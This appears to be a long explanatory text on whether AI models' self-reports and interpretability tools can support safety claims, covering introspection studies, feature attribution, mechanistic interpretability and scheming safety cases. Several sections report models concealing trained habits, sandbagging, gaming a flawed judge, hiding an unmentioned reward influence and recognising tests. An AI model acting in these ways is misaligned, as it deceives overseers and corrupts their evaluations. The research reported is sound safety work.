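The activations did contain the information, however. Ferrara trained a simple classifier to read them, and it detected the change with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in the other. In later layers, it made no errors on 48 test cases in either model. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident when Ferrara had altered its computation, and its confidence scored 0.647. So at least part of the problem is in how the models turn activations into words.

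The results of Ferrara and of Zou and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Zou and colleagues injected meaningful concepts at settings chosen to make them detectable, while Ferrara made changes that often had no meaning. A model is unlikely to learn to describe a disturbance that never occurs in training. But faults in real systems may also have no meaning, so a team can't count on a model to report them.

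### Faithful and unfaithful versions of a model

Most real reports concern something less artificial than an injected concept, such as the reasons for a choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes. Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine, with a weight of −100 for noise and −40 for price, and we put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1:

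Quiet, expensive machine: −100 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.9 = −56

Noisy, cheap machine: −100 × 0.7 − 40 × 0.1 = −74

He prefers the first machine because its total is higher. Atkinson and colleagues showed the model only such choices, not the weights, and did not train it to report the weights. They then asked it to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

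Early in training, the model chose well but described its choices inaccurately. After 1,000 steps, the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.83, although the choices had improved much less. The information about preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports may have been better able to use it.

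This gave the researchers a faithful and an unfaithful version of the model, which they compared for internal differences. They added an adapter (a small set of extra weights) to each version and trained both adapters on the same new character. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity score between the two sets of estimates is close to 1 if the same parts contribute to both. Over 32 pairs, the average score was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

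The method is promising because people can calculate the score without understanding a report or knowing whether it is true. But the scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlapped, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably classify a single one. A faithful model with a low score might be giving correct reports for the wrong reasons. All 32 faithful models shared one starting version and all 32 unfaithful models shared another, so some other difference between those versions could have contributed to the result.

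### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can train models to introspect, or at least to give accurate reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts, including some that weren't in its training data. After Ferrara trained one of the models that had failed the masked test, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, but its training had used changes of the same type in the same place.

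Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model trained to describe itself doesn't always just memorise descriptions, which would go out of date as its behaviour changed. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, and trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The training labels always described the original model, while a penalty discouraged large changes in the model's behaviour.

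The model's behaviour still changed a little during training. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The old label, that removing the hint changes the answer, is no longer correct. When the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's report matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgments of people's stories and 63 percent for whether the model would refuse a request.

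Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. A plausible explanation is that when most labels correctly describe the model, it can learn them by working out its own answer and reporting it. Consistent with this, they found the effect required about 70 percent of the labels to match the model's current behaviour. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the reports fitted the original model better. In the coupled model, changes to the activations that altered an answer usually altered the report in the same direction.

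The reports also reflected what a model learned in new training. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5 percent of the time. A model that hadn't learned those answers could only guess. However, each model practised explaining only one narrow task, so it isn't clear whether coupling would extend to a model's reasons in general.

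In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained a single adapter that makes any of the copies describe its habit. They then attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in its training data, including 56 models that other researchers had trained not to disclose their habits. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden habit 59 percent of the time using the adapter, compared with 53 percent using the next-best tool.

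The adapter was less effective at finding motives. One model had learned dozens of habits because they earned high scores from a flawed automatic judge. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never reported trying to get high scores.

False alarms are a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33 percent of the responses mentioned such behaviour. So did 15.8 percent of responses from models that didn't behave this way. If one model in 20 deliberately underperformed, only about one in ten of the responses mentioning it would come from a model that did so. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

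### What a safety engineer would need

An engineer would need to know how often a model's reports are wrong in cases where the truth is known. Suppose one system in ten had been tampered with, and a model were as good at reporting tampering as Claude Opus 4.1 was at reporting injected concepts, missing 80 percent of cases. A report that nothing is wrong would lower the probability of tampering only from 10 to about 8 percent. A report of tampering would be more informative, but 100 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. At that rate, fewer than half of the reports of tampering would be true.

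The error rate must also be measured on cases unlike those in training. In one experiment with a smaller model, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on seven types of habit. Models with the adapter described new habits of the same types in 64 percent of responses, but for models trained not to confess, the rate levelled off at about 10 percent. A hospital that had trained a model to report its reliance on planted hints would therefore need separate evidence before trusting the model's report that it had ignored a scanner mark.

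The hardest problem is that a model may learn to report whatever earns a reward. Developers can reward true reports only when they know the truth, and otherwise may reward reports that sound reasonable or reassuring. To check for this, they could change a model's behaviour without changing its training in self-report, then see whether its reports change too. In the experiment on refusing requests, the reports changed in only 63 percent of the cases that could reveal such a change.

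They should also run the test on a model they have trained to give reassuring reports whatever it does. If that model passes, the test can't support a safety claim about any other model. Where nobody can check a report against behaviour, a measure like the one Atkinson and colleagues propose might eventually help, but it would first have to work on individual models.

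## What can be learned by inspecting a network's internals?

A team that can't trust a model's reports about itself can still examine the model directly. It can record every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. Researchers use this access for feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, and for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact.

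### Sharing out the credit

Many attribution methods borrow a rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how the members of a team could fairly divide what they earn together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his rule to machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP, which treats the features of the input as the team and the output as their earnings.

Imagine that the features arrive one at a time in a random order. Each arrival may change the output, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. For feature *i* out of *n* features:

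φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that doesn't include *i*. The number of features in *S* is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a network outputs 1 when a scan shows both fluid and scarring, and 0 otherwise. To find the score for fluid, we need two sets:

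- With nothing else present, the fraction is 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, and adding fluid leaves the output at 0.
- With scarring present, the fraction is 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2, and adding fluid raises the output from 0 to 1.

The score for fluid is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. By the same reasoning, scarring also gets 1/2.

These scores are a fair division of credit, and Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving equal credit to interchangeable features. But they don't tell us what would happen if one feature were missing. Three quite different networks would give fluid and scarring the same scores:

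| Rule the network follows | Score for each feature | Output if we remove one feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both features are needed | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each feature adds a half | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A clinician who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether treating the fluid would change the recommendation.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every combination of features, so even a scan divided into only 20 regions would need about a million runs. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. To leave out a region of a scan, the analyst also has to replace it with something, such as a grey patch or the same region from other patients, and each choice may give different scores. A Shapley value therefore always depends on an assumption about what the input would look like without the feature.

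### Scores that don't depend on what the network learned

For images, analysts often use a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output. Many methods calculate this map from the network's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on those weights.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps meant to explain an image classifier's decisions depend on what the network has learned. One test replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. Another test compared maps from a network that had memorised shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels. Plain gradient maps, which show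 how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, passed these tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of a simple program that finds edges in a picture, which helps explain why people found them convincing.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that some of these results might be due to the images. If the object is the only thing in a picture with strong edges, maps from two very different networks may both highlight it. In experiments with specially designed tasks, they found that some of the original conclusions depended on the task. Their reply makes it harder to say which methods fail, but a map that stays the same after the network's weights are randomized still doesn't show what the network learned. Passing the checks is also a low standard, since a map can depend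 on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). Their theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the network's output for that input and a baseline, such as its average output. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

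Suppose, for example, that a network rates urgency from a single input, the thickness of the fluid. Its average rating is 0.3, and it gives this patient 0.7. A complete method has to give the thickness a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But slightly thicker fluid could raise this patient's rating in one network and lower it in another with the same average and the same rating for this patient, so we can't tell from the score which network we have.

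With more inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so Bilodeau and colleagues used linearity to extend the argument to each feature. They showed that for flexible models such as neural networks, no way of interpreting these scores is guaranteed to predict the model's behaviour better than random guessing. For example, someone who predicts a rise in the rating 30 percent of the time, regardless of the patient, will correctly predict 30 percent of the rises and wrongly predict a rise in 30 percent of the other cases.

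Despite these theorems, SHAP may still work on a particular network, because that network may be much simpler than the worst cases the theorems allow. Eric Günther and colleagues proved similar limits for several other types of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), and also found conditions under which explanations become informative. An analyst who relies on those conditions needs separate evidence that the network meets them.

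Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler solution of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times to find out. To learn how the rating depends on fluid, the analyst can vary the fluid in the scan and record the ratings. Attribution may still help the analyst choose what to vary, since nobody can try every possible change to 29 million brightness values.

### Taking a network apart

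According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), researchers in mechanistic interpretability aim to specify a network's whole computation, if possible as explicitly as a programmer's outline of an algorithm. They break the network into parts, work out what each part does, and test their account by changing a part and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

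The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that mechanistic interpretability follows the discovery strategies of the life sciences. A physiologist studying the heart identifies its chambers and valves, forms a theory of what each does, and may block a valve to test the theory. Kästner and Crook contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" approach, in which separate tools answer separate questions about a system. They think people need to know how a system's parts work together before judging whether it is safe. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms, though a network, unlike a heart, has no visibly separate parts.

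The obvious parts of a network to inspect are its neurons, but a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example of how this could happen. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 by itself will then look like a meaningless mixture of cats and chairs, but if every pair can stand for a concept, 100 neurons can store 4,950 concepts. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

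Researchers often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. It rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. These features are internal, unlike the parts of the input to which SHAP assigns scores. Someone then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training does not reward features for being understandable to people. A name may also describe something that usually accompanies the feature's real role, and so become inaccurate when the data change.

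One of the best-known circuits comes from work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", but it could have got there by working out that Dallas is in Texas, or just by associating Dallas with Austin. As Šekrst and Geld describe the study, it had three steps:

1. **Decompose.** The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the original but has parts that people can inspect.
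2. **Assign roles.** They drew a graph of which features contributed to which others. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin".
3. **Intervene.** They suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place. The model answered "Sacramento".

The intervention is the most convincing step because it could have failed. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, replacing the Texas feature with a California one should not have changed the answer to California's capital. In the 1990s Green doubted that anyone could justify "unit 123" in a connectionist network, and the Texas feature shows what such a justification could look like.

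The features, however, belong to the substitute network, which, like extracted rules, may match the original's outputs without working in the same way. Šekrst and Geld accept that the test reduces this problem, since the researchers observed the effect in the original model. The experiment also explains only how the model handled one type of question, and the graph for each prompt takes a great deal of human work.

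### More than one mechanism

A more basic objection is that several mechanisms may fit the same network equally well. Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. It has two hidden units, and it subtracts the second from the first to get its output:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---:|
| Both off | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One on | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both on | (1, 1) | 0 |

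One analyst says that the first unit detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are on, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Another says that the two units together count the inputs that are on, and the network checks whether the count is one. If we replace the hidden pattern for one combination of inputs with the pattern for another, as researchers did with Texas and California, both analysts predict the same output. We could try to distinguish the two explanations by forcing the hidden units to (0, 1), but no combination of inputs produces that pattern, and the second analyst can say that the pattern doesn't represent a count.

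In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of how they worked. They found that different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests.

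They suggest that an explanation may be adequate if it lets us predict and control a network. This is reasonable for the two analysts, who will never disagree about an input the network can receive. It is less reassuring for a large model, because researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the states it can reach. Two accounts may agree on every tested state and still disagree about an unusual input.

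Researchers have met similar difficulties in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, Lindsey wrote, and the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

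Others, including Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image classifier seemed to respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but he now thinks it detects a V shape that they share. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

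The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that these two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL itself. That is still a large improvement. But Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent main meaning might do something else in combination with others. If Cammarata is right, breaking networks into parts will be much easier, but researchers will still have to work out what the parts do together.

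### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to have a language model translate activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model to do this. The verbalizer receives a set of activations and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whose success the researchers measure as:

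1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations are on average 10 units from their mean by this measure, and the reconstructions are 3 units from the actual activations, the score is 0.7. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the verbalizer when its text differed too much from that style.

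In an experiment similar to the hint test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

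This is an intervention, like the one with Texas and California, and it is good evidence that the model's internal state included something about the reward that affected its choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and say the description captures the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the state might instead represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs, since these would respond to the change in the same way.

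Their main criticism of the training is that a description can contain enough information to identify a set of activations without explaining what those activations do. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could repeat the model's input text. The reconstructor is based on the same model, so it could recover much the same activations from that text, even though the description explained nothing about them. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that a description is a faithful explanation.

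The descriptions also contain many false statements. One described a text as mentioning a particular historical source when the text was only about the same period. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred over several words of the text were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text, but couldn't check statements about the model's suspicions or intentions in the same way.

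Where possible, the researchers used other methods to confirm the descriptions. For instance, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a graph of the model's features, made by a separate method, supported this.

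In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how much the descriptions help with such investigations. They gave essays to Qwen3-8B and asked about each writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves. The same was true when they asked about bloggers' ages and the periods of old books. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but couldn't state when asked.

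The tool was less helpful for explaining mistakes. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 questions with a mark next to each correct answer, then one with the mark next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether its answer changed. Another model then had to judge, from a description of the activations, whether the mark had caused the mistake. Its judgments stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and better versions of the tool made no clear difference.

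Bazzani and Mossing think that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which several tools that read activations, including this one, were no more useful than a transcript for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If so, these tools can't replace the hint test.

The tools are improving in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its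 reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people can learn less from what it writes and may need these tools more.

### A safety case for a general-purpose model

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. The case avoids the difficult question of what the model's aims are and argues that it lacks the ability to do severe harm in this way:

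1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled people, and would also need a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it can't cause severe harm through scheming.

The evidence for the second premise is behavioural. DeepMind's researchers tested the model on proxy tasks for the dangerous abilities, and it did poorly. They didn't rely on an account of the model's internal mechanisms. They published the tests and listed several reasons the argument might fail.

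*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review on which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit but found several parts missing. It doesn't define "severe harm" or say whether the assured system is just the language model or also includes its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted to know which later changes to the model would make the case invalid. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

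They also question the first premise, DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at acting covertly. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, even though nobody was acting covertly. This is a strong objection to the claim about people. It is a less direct objection to a case about scheming, since the update was an accident, but it shows that an ordinary change can do enormous damage when normal controls fail.

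On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues consider the test results moderate evidence that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence for what DeepMind wants to conclude, that the model lacks the abilities it would need in real use. This is partly because DeepMind hasn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They think black-box tests can't by themselves provide enough assurance when a mistake could be this serious.

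The model would need both abilities, but sandbagging could hide both at once, just as a hard input can make several programs that vote on an answer fail together. If the chance of each ability were 10 percent, treating them as independent would put the chance of both at 1 percent. That figure could be too low, which would make the case seem stronger than it is.

Inspecting the model could address part of this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests. They took descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Test transcripts were flagged much more often than ordinary use, even when the model had written nothing about being tested. Making the tests more realistic reduced these signs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the descriptions might reflect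 how artificial a prompt is rather than a belief about being tested. A safety team would have reason to worry in either case, because a model whose internal state differs in real use could also behave differently there.

A finding like this is a reason not to rely on behavioural evidence, but the absence of one is much less informative, because the tool reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and reconstructs its activations imperfectly. The tool can also raise false alarms. If one description in a thousand contained a mistaken reference, then at 50 descriptions per transcript it would flag about 5 percent of ordinary transcripts.

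DeepMind's conclusion is also unusually hard to support by inspection, because it is about something the model can't do. Successful interventions can show that a mechanism exists, but no number of them can rule out another one elsewhere in the network. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that better interpretability will help people set limits on the range of errors a model could make. Doing that from the internals alone would require something close to the complete account that has proved so difficult to produce.

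Inspection has been more useful for tracing known faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker on very little evidence. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is the closest this research has come to tracing an insulin pump's overdose to a faulty line of code. It also provides evidence from development, which Feakins and colleagues say safety cases for advanced AI lack. If developers corrected such data and the fault disappeared, a safety case could cite the data, the correction and the new test results, even if parts of the description that first pointed to the problem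 were wrong.

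## Which kind of explanation counts as evidence for which safety claim?

Rules, attribution scores, circuits and a model's own sentences are all explanations, but they don't all support the same claims. Ward and Habli offer engineers a reusable argument, or pattern, for choosing among them. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The engineer has to support this with three sub-claims:

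- **Right method:** the explanation is of the type that the claim needs, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the right people get the explanation, in the place where they work and at the time they need it.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while the maker of a self-driving car may need one only after an incident.

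Ward and Habli apply the pattern to the two-network retinal system. The audience is clinicians, who receive the explanation in the clinic with each recommendation. The method is the system's design, in which the system first maps the tissue and then recommends a referral, much as clinicians do. The format is the tissue map. Ward and Habli call this method faithful by definition because it uses the system's own logic to explain the system.

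The second network works from the tissue map, so the map is a step in the calculation, not a picture added afterwards. But both networks are themselves opaque, as Ward and Habli acknowledge. A doctor who sees fluid on the map knows that the second network had this information, but not whether the fluid led to the "urgent" result.

Under this pattern, engineers also decide how to test each sub-claim. For the sub-claim about format, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* suggests showing clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check that the maps are clear enough by themselves.

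### Taking a patient off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues looked for the points in a network's development where explanation methods can supply evidence. Their example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia.

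The study compared six types of model on the same hospital records. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 |
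| Random forest | 0.748 |

The convolutional network's lead is a reason to accept an opaque model, even though Rudin expects readable models to be competitive on this kind of tabular data. However, the comparison may overstate that lead. A random forest combines many decision trees and usually beats a single tree, but here it came last, which suggests that better tuning might have helped some of the alternatives.

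Jia and colleagues then used three explanation methods, each to support a different claim. The first claim was that they had trained the network on suitable data. They weren't sure whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so they trained one version with these patients and one without. They picked a test patient on whom the versions disagreed, and used influence functions to estimate how each training case had affected the mistaken prediction. For a network with a single weight, the formula would be:

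influence = −(slope of the test error × slope of the training error) / curvature of the total error

The slopes measure how fast each error changes as the weight increases. If they are 2 and −1, and the curvature is 4, the influence is 0.5, which is positive, so giving that training case more importance would make the test prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases came from patients who had needed the tube again, and the team left this group out.

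This is a sensible way to find problems in data, but one test patient is weak evidence for excluding a whole group. The excluded patients are also the ones for whom early removal went wrong. Relabelling them as "not ready" might have kept that information.

The second claim was that the network relies on medically relevant factors. The attribution method DeepLIFT ranked the patient's level of sedation first, followed by the oxygen supply, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The ranking matched clinicians' expectations and published checklists, which makes it plausible. To show that it is also faithful to the network, the team would have to change these inputs and check that the predictions change accordingly.

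The third claim was that the network is robust, and here the team used counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, as close as possible to the real one, that would have led to a different output. A useful one changes few features and gives them realistic values. One patient, a 78-year-old woman, had a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The score would have been 0.44 with five changes:

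- a breathing rate of 26 instead of 24
- an end-of-breath airway pressure of 5 instead of 10
- an arterial oxygen pressure of 108 instead of 124
- a different ventilator mode
- a successful trial of breathing without help.

Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for one patient. Each changed at least five features, which they took as a sign of robustness for this patient. But finding these counterfactuals doesn't prove that no smaller change would alter the prediction. They accept that they would need to examine many more patients.

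They also suggest that counterfactuals could help clinicians plan treatment, but this use needs great care. Faster breathing and less oxygen in the blood are hardly signs of recovery. Doctors lower the airway pressure when a patient improves, so low pressure may go with readiness without causing it. The counterfactual correctly describes what would change the network's output, but lowering the pressure to match it wouldn't necessarily make the patient readier.

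Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but can't assure safety by themselves. They use explanations alongside performance results in their safety argument, and claims about data quality and correct software still need separate evidence.

### Three levels of causal question

The airway-pressure example confuses two kinds of question that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, has spent decades separating. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, describes three levels, often called rungs:

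- **Association**, written P(*y* | *x*): what does seeing *x* tell us about *y*? For example, what does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- **Intervention**, written P(*y* | do(*x*)): what happens to *y* if we bring about *x*? For example, will my headache go away if I take aspirin?
- **Counterfactuals**, written P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′): given that *x*′ and *y*′ happened, would *y* have happened with *x* instead? For example, was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

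Someone who can answer questions at one level of Pearl's hierarchy can also answer those at lower levels. But according to *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), data from one level are virtually always not enough to answer questions at higher levels.

Suppose a network flags 90 percent of scans that show fluid and 10 percent of those that don't, and nothing else affects its output. Half of all scans carry a faint scanner mark. The marked scans come from a clinic with sicker patients, so 80 percent of them show fluid, compared with 20 percent of unmarked scans.

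P(flag | mark) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(flag | no mark) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(flag | do(mark)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

P(flag | do(no mark)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Marked scans are almost three times as likely to be flagged, but adding or erasing the mark does not affect whether a scan is flagged. The clinic is a confounder, a common cause of the mark and the flag.

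A structural causal model can separate the two. It is a directed graph with equations that describe how each variable changes when someone sets another. Here the arrows would run from the clinic to both the mark and the fluid, and from the fluid to the flag. If the graph is right, an analyst can calculate the last two lines from ordinary records.

A team that has the network can easily add the mark to some scans and run them again, so it can directly answer even counterfactual questions about the network's output. Such questions are still hard to answer about patients or traffic. Pearl points out, for example, that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

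### Scoring methods by what they produce

In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and two colleagues, all at the chip company NVIDIA, used Pearl's rungs to judge explanation methods for self-driving cars. They argue that safety standards call for particular types of evidence, such as a chain of causes and effects, and that some popular methods can't produce the right type however well engineers apply them.

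The criteria come from publications on safety assurance. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) guides developers through six stages, from defining the scope of the safety work to putting the model into use. ISO 26262, a car-industry standard, covers harm from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as built but can't handle a situation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) combines ISO 21448 with AMLAS in a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.

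Priyadershi and colleagues turned these into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life. They then scored each method on whether its type of output could meet each criterion, giving 2 points for "satisfies", 1 for "partial" and 0 for "fails". For example, one criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model satisfies it because its graph consists of arrows. A counterfactual partly satisfies it because it can suggest one path at a time. SHAP fails because a ranked list of features has no arrows.

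| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structural causal model | Graph with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from an effect back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Altered input with a different output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Model's stated action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
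| GradCAM | Heat map over an image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, they compared the best causal method with the best of the other four:

(best causal score − best other score) / highest possible score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. The criteria are a directed chain of cause and effect, the size of each effect, control of confounders, and a list of conditions that trigger the hazard. The structural causal model scores 8 and the counterfactual, the best of the others, scores 3:

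(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

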